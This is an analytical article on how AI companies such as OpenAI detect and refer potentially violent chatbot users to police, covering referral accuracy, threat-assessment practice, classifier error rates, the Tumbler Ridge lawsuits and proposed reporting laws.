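More than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week, according to a company statement quoted by The Record. If OpenAI continued at the same rate, it would make about 800 referrals a year, or roughly one for every 1.1 million weekly users. Even this small number puts some limits on how accurate the referrals can be, depending on what OpenAI is trying to predict.

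If ChatGPT users committed mass attacks at the American rate of about one person in nine million a year, there would be about 100 attackers among them. Even if OpenAI referred every one, they would account for at most one in eight of its 800 referrals. But at roughly the worldwide homicide rate, about 45,000 users would kill someone in a year, so 800 referrals could include fewer than 2 per cent of them, even if every referral were correct.

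Both estimates are crude, because ChatGPT's users are not a random sample of people and many killers never mention their plans to a chatbot. OpenAI also wants to prevent harm other than killing, such as the stalking in Zhou's case. But the estimates show that a company making this many referrals cannot be catching most future killers, and that most of the people it refers will not be future mass attackers.

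OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page reports 146 government requests for the content of users' accounts, 620 for other data and 28 emergency requests between January and June 2026, up from 75, 224 and 10 in the previous six months. In these cases, unlike in referrals, the authorities approached the company, often because they were already investigating someone. The rise shows that investigators are asking for more user data, not that OpenAI is detecting more dangerous people.

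The same page lists 126,597 reports to the American clearinghouse for child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2026, about 300 times the quarterly rate of referrals to law enforcement. The gap is unsurprising because the law requires those reports and they involve no prediction.

### What figures would show whether referrals are accurate?

A count of referrals does not reveal the PPV or the sensitivity. Two invented companies could each make 200 referrals with very different results:

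| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| People referred | 200 | 200 |
| Of those, people preparing an attack | 100 | 4 |
| All users preparing an attack | 125 | 400 |
| PPV | 50% | 2% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 1% |

To calculate the PPV, OpenAI would need to know what the police found out about each person it referred. Arrests are an imperfect measure, as the Bonita Springs case suggests. A better measure would be the number of cases in which investigators found independent evidence of preparation, such as a recently bought weapon or visits to the target's home.

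Some referrals will remain uncertain even after a good investigation. OpenAI could report these separately instead of counting them as successes or mistakes, which would give a range for the PPV.

Sensitivity is harder to calculate because it depends on the people OpenAI did not refer. After an attack or a foiled plot, the police could ask whether the suspect had used ChatGPT. OpenAI could then record whether its software had flagged the account, whether a reviewer had read it and what the reviewer decided. Tumbler Ridge would count as a success for the software and a miss for the referral decision. The record would still leave out attackers whose accounts nobody could trace and plotters who gave up before anyone noticed them.

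The company would also need to publish figures for each stage. If its software flags 50,000 accounts and reviewers refer 200, a high PPV among those 200 does not show how many harmless conversations the reviewers read, or how many of the other 49,800 accounts belonged to dangerous people.

OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, with updates every six months. It has promised anonymised examples and "relevant data" on the effectiveness of its safeguards. Rijo points out that OpenAI has not committed to publishing the number of bans or of chats ended automatically, or a breakdown of referrals by country. If the report gives only another total for referrals, a rise from 200 to 400 could mean that more users were dangerous, that OpenAI had lowered its threshold again, or that it had hired enough reviewers to clear its backlog.

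## What would threat assessment change in the monitoring of AI conversations?

Threat assessors now come across chatbot conversations in their investigations. Mark Follman interviewed five leaders of the profession in the United States and Canada for Mother Jones, and one described half a dozen recent cases in which the person under investigation had been using a chatbot. Investigators found the conversations only after opening the cases for other reasons. An AI company, by contrast, sees the conversation first and often learns nothing else about the person.

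### What a chat log can show

A chat log can contain the kind of disclosure that many attackers make to a friend or a diary, and it records when each message was sent. The man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025 had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts and asked it what happens to school shooters in court and when the student union would be busiest. A boy in Finland who stabbed three girls at his school in May 2025 had made hundreds of queries over nearly four months, some about past mass killings.

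A record that long can show change. An assessor can see when a user first mentioned a former boss, how often the name came up each month after that, and when general anger turned into questions about the boss's routine. A diary might show the same progression, but the police usually read it after an attack.

Andrea Ringrose, a threat assessment practitioner in Vancouver, told Mother Jones that chatbots produce "facilitated fixation". She said vulnerable people go to chatbots for validation and within minutes can assemble a plan they could not have made alone. Another practitioner said getting technical information gives insecure people a feeling of power. These are impressions from confidential cases, and one interviewee cautioned that such cases don't prove the technology alone causes violence.

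If Ringrose is right, a plan in a chat log may be weaker evidence of commitment than a plan in a notebook. Somebody who has spent three weeks studying a building has shown commitment, but a user can get a plan from a chatbot by typing one question, which may show very little. An assessor should therefore read the chatbot's replies as well as the user's messages, and give more weight to details that came from the user.

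### What a chat log leaves out

The company cannot be sure who typed the messages, because people share accounts and give false names. It cannot see whether the user owns a gun, as the conflicting reports about Darren Zhou's weapons illustrate. A relative could say whether the user has talked like this for 20 years or started last month, but the log contains only the conversation.

Intent is the hardest thing to judge. A second article in Mother Jones (2026) describes a Texas teenager who spent hours asking ChatGPT to create scenarios in which he entered his school and opened fire. OpenAI's leaders decided not to contact the authorities, and the company knows of no violence by him since. His conversations could look the same whether he was planning an attack that he later abandoned or never meant to carry one out.

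Monitoring also misses many conversations on business accounts, because AI companies generally promise to examine them only in exceptional circumstances. More than 9 million people use ChatGPT through business plans. An industry source told Mother Jones that such accounts were often "a total blind spot". Most of the half-dozen cases involved a risk of violence at work, and an employee with a grievance may well describe it in a work account.

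### Flag acts, not traits or violent language

A threat assessor would not open a case just because a user is young, male, unemployed or depressed. Violent language is also a poor reason to open one, particularly where people use chatbots for fiction. *Beyond Her* (2026), a study of role-play companions, found that violence was the most commonly flagged category on each of seven days, at roughly 9 to 12 per cent.

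Simple detectors are bad at telling fiction and quotation from real threats. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, searched 777,000 English conversations from 2023 for phrases that express hostility towards the chatbot. They checked 73 messages flagged as threats and judged only 36 to be real. They counted quotations, fiction, role-play and requests for translation as false positives. Threatening a chatbot is different from threatening a person, but a phrase list used to find threats against people would also flag novelists.

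Language models can use more context, but their results vary widely. *AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) tested how well 20 models could find harmful chatbot behaviour in 2,123 conversations that users of the companion app Replika had posted on Reddit. Human reviewers had judged 465 of the conversations harmless. The models wrongly labelled between 3 and 90 per cent of these as harmful, depending on the model. In one harmless role-play, the user played a captive being dragged away by a man, and some models labelled it physical aggression.

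Those error rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary chats, because Ren and colleagues included only conversations that at least four of six screening models had already called unsafe. But the harmless conversations that reach a company's reviewers are also difficult cases, selected in a similar way. A low rate of false alarms is also not enough, because the model that raised the fewest put only 53 per cent of all the conversations in the right category.

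Flagging acts means looking for users who do things such as search for a real person's address, try to get a weapon, or tell the chatbot about a visit to the target's workplace. A novelist might ask about some of these too, but has less reason to ask when a particular living person leaves work.

There is a little evidence that a language model can recognise such acts consistently. Acklin, Topping and colleagues (2025), in *Pioneering Artificial Intelligence Integration Into Forensic Risk Assessment*, gave ChatGPT-4o a short guide to TRAP-18 and an anonymised account of a real case, which two trained people also assessed. All three agreed on all eight warning behaviours. They agreed much less on the ten longer-standing characteristics, and when the researchers reworded one of these, ChatGPT also changed its answers on two others. ChatGPT took less than two minutes, while the people took two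 and a half to three hours.

This was a single case, and someone had already gathered and written up the facts. Reid Meloy, one of the four authors, owns TRAP-18 and earns money from it. The result suggests that a model could help sort evidence, but it doesn't show that one could find that evidence in months of chat.

### Read the whole course of the conversations

People often reveal trouble gradually, which makes it much harder for chatbots to notice. In *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) wrote everyday conversations in which a user gave five hints of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. One version put all five hints in a single message, and the other spread them over 21 messages. Three mental health support workers decided what a good response would be.

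Four of the six models, including GPT-5.5, met that standard in 26 to 59 per cent of conversations when the hints came together, but in only 3 to 6 per cent when they were spread out. The two Claude models did better, at 68 to 97 per cent when the hints came together and 59 to 87 per cent when they were spread out. The test concerned distress rather than violence, and it measured the chatbots' replies rather than a company's monitoring software. Still, software that judged one message at a time would also do worse when the hints were spread out.

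Human assessors make this mistake too. Peart and colleagues cite a British government analysis of domestic killings, which found that some police assessments made before the killings had each considered only the latest incident.

Earlier messages can also explain later ones. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a user of the mental health chatbot Ash who invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm, in which black meant "intensely thinking of it". When the user later wrote only in the code, Ash's safety classifier did not trigger, but a reviewer who had read the earlier explanation would have understood the messages.

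OpenAI has begun to carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that a model writes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT can use them for a limited time when a serious concern arises. In OpenAI's tests spanning several conversations, safe responses in cases of possible harm to others improved by 52 per cent. OpenAI does not give the starting rate, so this could mean a rise from 20 to about 30 per cent, or from 60 to about 91 per cent.

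The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain errors, and an error could affect how ChatGPT treats the user in later conversations. A threat assessor would also want the notes to record reassuring facts, such as a new job or a creative writing course. Deciding how long to keep the notes is difficult because some attackers prepare for years, but keeping notes that long would mean storing suspicions about many people who never did anything harmful.

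### Use the classifier to open a case

The most relevant error rates come from the health company Sword Health. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that looks for danger to the user and to other people. A small classifier reads each message and everything before it. If the classifier finds possible danger, a second model checks whether the user was exaggerating, speaking in metaphor or describing the past.

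The researchers tested the system on simulated conversations that psychologists had labelled. For danger to others, it had a sensitivity of 92 per cent and a specificity of 93 per cent, and 84 per cent of its flags were correct. But about a third of the simulated conversations involved such danger. If only one in 1,000 did, which is probably still higher than the rate on a general chatbot, about 1.3 per cent of the flags would be correct.

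Even the 84 per cent depends on how many psychologists must agree that a conversation is dangerous. Areias and colleagues counted a conversation as dangerous if at least one psychologist thought so. When they required a majority, the share of correct flags for danger to others fell to 55 per cent, while the results for self-harm hardly changed. The psychologists evidently found it harder to agree about danger to others. They also judged only text from simulated users, so nobody could check whether the people flagged went on to attack anyone.

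A company should therefore treat a flag as a reason to look further. This need not be prohibitively expensive, because cheap software can select which chats a more expensive model reviews. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* reports that this arrangement cut the expensive model's work on one large set of real chats by 97 per cent. That system was designed to detect risky behaviour by the chatbot, and its developers did not test it on requests for fiction and role-play, which cause the most confusion.

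### Check what the classifier misses

A company that reads only flagged conversations never finds out what its software misses. Stamatis and colleagues, some of whom work for Ash's maker, looked for such misses in conversations about suicide and self-harm. They had clinicians read 600 conversations, chosen at random from 20,000 real ones, without seeing the software's results. The clinicians found six that involved suicide or self-harm. A language model used as a judge had flagged all six, along with five that did not involve either.

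Ash offered crisis resources in all six conversations. By the rule of three, it probably failed to offer them when it should have in no more than 0.5 per cent of all conversations. This is limited reassurance, because only 1 per cent of the sample involved self-harm. With six cases, the judge's true sensitivity could have been as low as 54 per cent.

Far fewer than 1 in 100 conversations involve planning an attack, so a random sample of 600 would almost certainly contain no examples. Auditors would learn more from conversations that the monitor almost flagged. Stamatis and colleagues also reviewed 318 such conversations, which the judge had flagged in only one or two of four attempts, and found none in which Ash had wrongly failed to offer help.

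Random checks are still useful for more common problems. Zeng and colleagues examined 29 messages that neither of their detectors had flagged and found four that should have been flagged.

### Seek outside evidence before a grave step

Reviewers can check some details without contacting anyone. If a user says that his appeal against dismissal is on the 28th, an earlier upload may include the letter that sets the date. If he asks about the layout of a named office, public records may show whether the office exists. The chatbot can also ask why he wants to know. He may lie, but reviewers can compare his answer with the rest of his conversations.

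Threat assessment also requires somebody to talk to people who know the user. In most cases only the police or another outside body can do this, so the company should ask them to check specific facts when it makes a referral. The referral should include the chatbot's replies, the dates, any innocent explanation the reviewers considered, and a list of what the reviewers don't know. The police can then begin with a preliminary inquiry, as the National Threat Assessment Center recommends, instead of treating the company's suspicion as a finding.

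In the Tumbler Ridge case, officers had once confiscated guns from Jesse Van Rootselaar's home and later returned them, according to Mother Jones. Those guns were not used in the attack, but an assessor would have wanted to know about them.

Checking takes time, so if a user says he is going to shoot someone tonight, the company should call the police first and send a fuller account afterwards.

### Match the response to the evidence

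The possible responses range from declining to answer one question to calling the police. The pairings in this table are only a sketch.

| What the conversations show | Response |
|---|---|
| A violent story with no real target | None |
| A request for tactical detail and no other sign of danger | Refuse the detail |
| Growing anger at a real person, with no sign of planning | Ask what is wrong and suggest people who can help |
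| Repeated returns to the same fantasy of an attack | End the chat and have a reviewer read the history |
| A real target and steps towards an attack | Refer the case to the police |

*Between 988 and 911*, from the Social Science Research Council, outlines a framework from New York University's Center on Tech Policy that makes similar distinctions. Companies would refer only credible, specific and imminent threats of serious violence, and only after human review. They would use discretion with material that is worrying but not clearly illegal, and could direct some users to 988, the American crisis line. Unlike the framework, the table allows a referral before an attack is imminent.

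**De-escalation.** An experienced threat assessor told Mother Jones that young mass shooters are often highly ambivalent about killing others and themselves. He recommended asking what is wrong, showing care and encouraging them to tell an adult. After reading a long exchange in which a reporter posed as a would-be shooter, he said almost nothing in ChatGPT's replies would have supported that ambivalence. He knew of no evidence that chatbots could yet respond adequately.

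**Bans.** Van Rootselaar had a second account, and a practitioner told Mother Jones that people often get round a ban "and keep going". A Canadian law enforcement source thought OpenAI's ban on Van Rootselaar looked like an attempt to limit the company's own risk. A threat assessor might prefer to leave an account open, block tactical help and keep watching while reviewers decide what to do. That would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's policy of immediately revoking access after a serious offence, and the company would look terrible if the user attacked someone in the meantime.

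OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an option between referring a user to a crisis line and calling the police. An adult user can name a friend or relative, whom OpenAI may alert if the user seems at serious risk of self-harm. ChatGPT first tells the user that this may happen, and a trained person reviews the case, ideally within an hour. The alert gives the general reason for concern but no transcript.

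The feature covers only self-harm. Extending it to violence would be risky if the contact were the target, as a wife or parent might be. Someone determined to attack could also remove the contact or never name one. The extended feature would probably work best for people who are frightened by their own thoughts and want someone to step in.

ThroughLine, a startup that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use to direct users to crisis services, is exploring whether it could also direct users to specialist support to prevent violent extremism, according to The Express Tribune (2026).

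### Follow up and close the case

Companies could require their reviewers, like threat assessors, to explain why a person no longer seems dangerous before closing the case. A threat assessment leader in American law enforcement told Mother Jones that companies worry about reporting someone wrongly and "talk themselves out of it", even though they have documented the concern. Reviewers who have to write down why a user is unlikely to attack may notice that their only reason is that no attack has happened yet.

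Reviewers should also set a date to look at the case again, such as the day after a court hearing the user has been dreading. If the concern proves mistaken, the company should lift any restrictions and delete the notes after a fixed period. If it has referred someone to the police, it should ask what they found, since otherwise its reviewers will never learn which of their judgements were wrong.

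### One user under two systems

Martin is a hypothetical 41-year-old who lost his job as a warehouse supervisor in January. One company gives him a risk score each month and flags him if it reaches 70. He gets 45 points for being male, divorced, unemployed, depressed and living alone, and up to 40 more for violent language. Another company follows the approach described here.

| Month | What Martin types | Score | Threat assessment approach |
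|---|---|---|---|
| February | Uploads his dismissal letter and asks how to appeal | 45 | No action |
| March | Writes a gory story about a sacked man who shoots his boss | 85 | A reviewer finds no real names or places and closes the case |
| April | Mentions his former manager in 25 of 30 chats, up from 2 of 30 in February | 50 | The chatbot asks how he is coping and suggests talking to someone |
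| May | Asks which nights the manager works late and how soon he could get a rifle, and says nobody will laugh at him after the 28th | 55 | A reviewer reopens the case |

The score reaches the threshold only in March, because of the story. A reviewer at the first company sees that it is fiction and dismisses the flag. In May, Martin's messages contain hardly any violent language, so nobody looks at them.

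At the second company, the reviewer reads everything since February and confirms from the letter that Martin's appeal is on the 28th. The reviewer looks for an innocent explanation but finds no mention of hunting or of a reason to meet the manager. The March story, which meant little by itself, is now worth rereading. The company sends the police the full exchange and tells them it does not know whether Martin has a gun.

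The police speak to the manager and Martin's brother. The brother might say that Martin bought a rifle last week and has been parking outside the warehouse at night. Or he might say that the rifle is for their father's farm, and that Martin asked about the manager's shifts because he wants to return some keys when she isn't there. The messages fit both accounts. If the police confirm the second account, they can check on Martin again after the appeal and then close the case.

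The example is unfair to scoring because the first company chose its points badly. A better formula could count the questions about the manager's shifts and the rifle, and include the fact that they followed two months of growing preoccupation. That formula would use much of the threat assessor's approach, but someone would still have to speak to the brother.

### Objections

A company cannot interview a user's neighbours, so it cannot carry out a full threat assessment by itself. Its reviewers can do the early part, which is to decide whether the conversations justify asking someone else to investigate.

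The approach therefore depends on whoever receives the referral. Michael German, a former FBI agent and civil liberties advocate, told Mother Jones that this kind of monitoring produces many false alarms, and that police have often responded badly to reports. If the local force has no trained assessors, a careful referral may still lead to an unnecessary arrest or be ignored.

**Deeper review intrudes further on privacy.** Reading four months of conversations, which may cover the user's health, marriage and debts, exposes much more than reading one flagged message. Most users whose histories reviewers read will be harmless. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots* describes a similar conflict between safety and privacy requirements in detecting suicidal users.

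A company can reduce the intrusion by having a model search the history and show reviewers only the relevant passages. But the model might leave out the message where the user mentions his writing group. A reasonable compromise is to let reviewers open the full history only when the passages include a real target or a step towards an attack, and to record each time they do.

**Expert reviewers are scarce.** The two human assessors in the study by Acklin and colleagues took up to three hours on a case, even though the facts were already written up. Suppose a company makes 200 referrals in three months and fully assesses ten users for each one it refers. At three hours each, the 2,000 assessments would take 6,000 hours, the work of about a dozen full-time experts over that period. A large company could afford that many, though real cases would often take longer. It could not afford a full assessment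 of every flag, so less specialised staff and software would still make most of the early decisions.

**Some users will probably disclose less if they assume that staff may read their chats.** The nearest evidence comes from an experiment cited by Peart and colleagues, in which a virtual interviewer asked people about their mental health. Those who believed the interviewer was fully automated reported less fear of disclosure and showed more sadness than those who believed a person was involved.

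The experiment did not involve violent thoughts or the police, so it cannot show how large the effect would be. If someone who is frightened by his own violent thoughts says nothing about them, the chatbot can neither calm him nor suggest a person to call. Companies could limit this effect by explaining in advance what does and does not lead to a referral, and making clear that describing a violent thought is not enough.

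## Should the law require AI companies to report dangerous users?

The main US federal law on disclosing private communications lets a company tell the police about a user in an emergency, but does not require it to. The plaintiffs in the 41 lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting are asking a California court to find that OpenAI had a duty to warn the police anyway. Canada's government has proposed a milder rule that would require companies to disclose how they decide whom to report. Much of the legal argument draws on a California case about a patient who told his doctors whom he meant to kill.

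### The Tarasoff case

Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his doctors he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The doctors decided that he should be confined, and they notified the campus police. The police found him rational and released him after he promised to stay away from her. He later killed her, and her parents sued the university.

In 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that therapists have a duty to people other than their patients. According to *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026), a therapist who determines, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to a reasonably identifiable victim must take reasonable care to protect that person. Under California's current statute, therapists can meet this duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. Twenty-nine states now impose a duty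 to warn or protect, 17 others permit therapists to break confidentiality without requiring it, and four recognise no such duty.

Poddar's doctors told the police, as many people say OpenAI should have done. The police misjudged him, and nobody warned Tarasoff. If AI companies had the full California duty, they would also have to try to reach the person under threat. That might have been possible for the woman Darren Zhou threatened, but not for the pupils of a school that a user never names. Courts have disagreed about such cases since the Tarasoff ruling. Some ask only whether the harm was foreseeable, while others require a closer connection between the danger and a particular victim.

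### Are AI companies enough like therapists?

Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, favours a narrow duty for AI companies. She argues that a company may have special knowledge of a danger, as Poddar's doctors did, but less reason than they had to keep it secret. Therapists who warn a victim break a promise of confidentiality that their profession and the law take seriously. AI companies have made much weaker promises, so a duty to warn would conflict less with their other obligations.

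But weak legal protection doesn't mean that users expect no privacy, and a duty to report could still discourage them from disclosing violent thoughts.

Lior acknowledges that moderators lack a therapist's training and that a company has far more users than a therapist has patients, so she expects many false positives.

It can also be hard to say when a company knows something. Lior describes a lawsuit against Google by the father of Jonathan Gavalas, who killed himself after what the complaint calls a romantic relationship with the chatbot Gemini. According to the complaint, Google's systems flagged his account 38 times in five weeks, but the company never restricted it. If nobody read the flags, Google might argue that it did not know he was in danger. The father could then cite the words "should determine" in the Tarasoff rule, since Google arguably ought to have had someone review the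 flags.

### What the law already permits

The Stored Communications Act generally forbids American communication and storage services from disclosing what their users write. One exception, for emergencies, allows but does not require a provider to give the contents to a government agency if the provider believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure "without delay".

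This wording fits a user who says he will shoot someone tonight much better than one who may attack in eight months. If the Act covers chatbots, OpenAI may have a weaker legal basis for reporting people under its newer, looser criteria than it had when it waited for an imminent threat.

Courts have not settled whether the Act covers them. OpenAI cited it in the Tumbler Ridge litigation as a reason to keep the attacker's chats secret, but the judge found that the company had not shown the Act applies to ChatGPT. The ruling was about sealing documents, so another court could decide differently after fuller argument. If the Act doesn't apply, it does not stop OpenAI from reporting users in less urgent cases, though privacy laws and the company's own promises might.

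The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires hosting services, such as social networks, to promptly inform the authorities when they learn of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety, including a crime that is likely to happen. The Act also rules out any general obligation to monitor users. It is less clear whether a private conversation with a chatbot counts as hosting.

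### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

Victims' families filed the first seven suits, and people including teachers and students at the school filed 30 more in September 2026 (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the new suits on OpenAI's decision to walk away from mediation. The province and the local school district have since sued too.

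The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of negligence. They say two employees who reviewed Jesse Van Rootselaar's account believed she posed a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. If so, the reviewers recognised the danger and someone above them rejected their advice. OpenAI says the case did not meet its threshold.

OpenAI first argued that the cases belong in British Columbia because they concern the province's police, mental health treatment, gun rules and schools (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The individual plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone involved in reviewing the account was based in California. They also argued that under British Columbia's wrongful death rules, some families could recover little more than funeral costs, so where the cases are heard could largely determine how much compensation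 they receive.

In October, Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relied on the therapists' duty, arguing that ChatGPT played a therapist-like role for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI's lawyers answered in November that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist under California law (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). That answer is strong if the duty depends on a licence, but weaker if a court asks, as Lior does, what the company knew and what relationship it had with the user.

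The lawyers also argued that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games. That argument applies better to the claims about what ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar than to the claim that OpenAI failed to call the police. Even if the court finds that OpenAI had a duty to warn, the plaintiffs will have to show that a warning would probably have made a difference even though the police already knew her.

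In the latest ruling, on 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered most of the attacker's chat logs to be released on 8 December, withholding conversations about making weapons and explosives. The ruling did not decide liability. She called ChatGPT's responses to someone who had identified herself as a minor with mental health problems "a central issue" in the cases, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI could therefore lose because of what ChatGPT said, without the court deciding whether AI companies must report users.

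### Canada's bill and the new state laws

Canada's federal government introduced Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act, in 2026. Under section 51 of the first-reading text, if a user expressed an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, a chatbot would have to break off the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service where a person was available. The same would apply to suicide and self-harm.

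This rule depends on what the user has written, so software can apply it without predicting an attack. A mistaken interruption does little harm, but an abrupt interruption could end a conversation in which a user was beginning to talk himself out of violence.

The chatbot sections of Canada's Bill C-34 contain no duty to notify the police. A company would have to tell a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, what criteria, "if any", it uses to decide whether to notify them. It would also report how many notifications it made, to which agencies and in what circumstances. The commission would issue guidelines on when to notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), according to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*.

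These figures would show how often companies notify the police but not how often they are right to, because the bill does not require companies to report what the police found. Regulations could add that requirement. The bill would let accredited researchers request companies' data, but it forbids companies from telling them the circumstances of any police notification, so outsiders would still struggle to judge those notifications.

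The bill tells the chatbot to direct the user to a crisis service, but does not tell the company to send the conversation there. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* nevertheless objects that the "crisis services" might include the RCMP, and that police would then receive private chats. British Columbia's attorney general at the time, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but thought it did less than the province wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026).

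New laws in New York and California deal with how chatbots treat children, not with when companies should call the police. New York's law, signed in October 2026 and effective from January 2027, bans a dozen kinds of "unsafe" companion chatbot features for users under 18. California will require chatbot developers to assess the risks to children and submit to an independent audit (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

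### A common threshold or more transparency?

Eby has called for national rules on when AI companies must contact the police. The best argument for such rules is that a company deciding alone has its own interests to consider, including avoiding bad publicity and keeping customers who dislike being watched. If the plaintiffs are right about the two reviewers, a legal threshold could have given the reviewers something stronger than a recommendation. A shared threshold would also stop a dangerous user from choosing the company with the most lenient policy and make companies' referral figures easier to compare.

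Canadian law already requires doctors to report suspected child abuse, banks to report suspicious transactions and internet providers to report child sexual abuse material. In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, a commentary for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, law professor Diab argues that those reports concern possible crimes, whereas an AI company would have to predict a crime from fragments of language. Diab expects that companies under a strict duty would send the police large numbers of ambiguous cases, and the police would then have to find the missing context.

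He points out that in Tumbler Ridge the police knew a lot about the attacker that OpenAI did not. This supports his view that a company cannot assess a threat alone, but it is also a reason to share information, because the police had not seen her chats.

One compromise is an independent body of trained threat assessors, which would receive reports from companies and pass on only the serious ones. Canada's financial intelligence agency does something similar with reports from banks. Diab accepts that this could reduce over-reporting but objects that the assessors would still have only fragments of information, and that companies would still be scanning private conversations. Letting the assessors check police records would partly address the first objection, but it would mean looking up many people who have done nothing wrong.

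Diab prefers voluntary standards that companies work out with governments, police and health professionals. After the shooting, for example, OpenAI promised Canada's AI minister to review past cases again under its new criteria. Companies can make such promises quickly and change them as people learn what works. But a voluntary standard binds only companies that agree to it, and their cooperation has limits. OpenAI has gone to court to challenge an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner for documents related to the shooting, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

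Michael Geist, who also opposes mandatory reporting, would begin by making companies publish their standards for escalating a case and how many disclosures they make to the police each year. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, he warns that a reporting duty could spread from chatbots to emails, text messages and stored documents, and so cover almost everything people write. He would judge OpenAI on whether it had a sound process and followed it. He disagrees with Eby less than his title suggests, because he accepts that the government should develop uniform requirements if the published standards prove too strict. The Canadian bill is fairly close to his proposal.

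The New York University framework would require AI companies to keep, disclose and follow a policy for handling violent planning. As the Social Science Research Council summarises it, companies would have no general duty to monitor users, and would be held accountable for applying the policy in good faith. The framework would limit referrals to credible, specific and imminent threats, which should keep reports few enough for the police to investigate properly. But OpenAI saw no imminent planning in Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025, so the framework would probably not have required a referral then either.

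### Why a duty could produce too many reports

A company that can be sued for missing an attacker, but not for reporting a harmless user, has a strong reason to report anyone who might be dangerous. Suppose that it pays $10 million whenever it fails to report somebody who then attacks. A report costs $100 in staff time and ends the company's liability, whatever the police do next. If p is the chance that the user will attack and F is what the company pays for each false report, reporting saves it money when

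p × $10 million > $100 + (1 − p) × F

| Cost to the company of a false report (F) | Chance of an attack above which reporting pays |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.001% (1 in 100,000) |
| $40,000 | 0.4% (1 in 250) |
| $400,000 | 3.8% (1 in 26) |

The last two thresholds match the earlier ones for a police visit, which counted the harm to a wrongly reported person. In the first row the company ignores that harm, so it would save money by reporting everyone flagged by the billion-user detector with 99 per cent specificity, including about ten million harmless people. A real company would report far fewer people, since it would otherwise lose its customers, but it would still have an incentive to over-report.

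Making companies pay for false reports would raise the threshold for reporting, but it might also deter justified reports. Under the New York University framework, a company that followed its policy in good faith would not be liable for a missed attack, so it would have little to gain from reporting weak cases.

The evidence that reporting duties cause over-reporting is only suggestive. The American officers who suspected Meta of sending too many child-abuse tips out of fear of penalties were giving their impression and had not measured the law's effect. Most referrals to Britain's Prevent programme proved unnecessary, but there is no comparable figure from before its reporting duty began, so it is unclear how much of this the duty caused.

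### Why a duty could make companies look less

A duty that begins only when a company knows about a danger gives the company a reason not to find out. Lior warns that an overly broad duty could lead companies to stop monitoring altogether, though she expects courts to reject deliberate ignorance. A company could also reduce its knowledge in ways that are harder to condemn, such as deleting conversations sooner or promising business customers that staff won't read them. Both protect privacy, so a court would struggle to tell whether the company's main reason was privacy or avoiding the duty.

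Lawmakers could extend the reporting duty to dangers that a company should have known about. The company would then have a reason to search every conversation, and Lior fears that governments could misuse what the company collected. In the United States, requiring companies to search might also violate the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches by the government and by private parties acting for it.

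OpenAI has shown little sign of monitoring users less since the shooting. It has promised to expand detection, even though the lawsuits rely heavily on the fact that its software flagged the account and its staff read the chats. But OpenAI is under intense public scrutiny, and a smaller company sued over what its reviewers saw might decide to monitor less.

Section 51 of the Canadian bill would make it harder for AI companies to avoid monitoring conversations, because a chatbot can interrupt every user who expresses an intention to kill only if software checks every conversation. But no employee would have to read the conversation afterwards, so a company could interrupt the chat and show the user a crisis line without ever learning whom the user wanted to kill.
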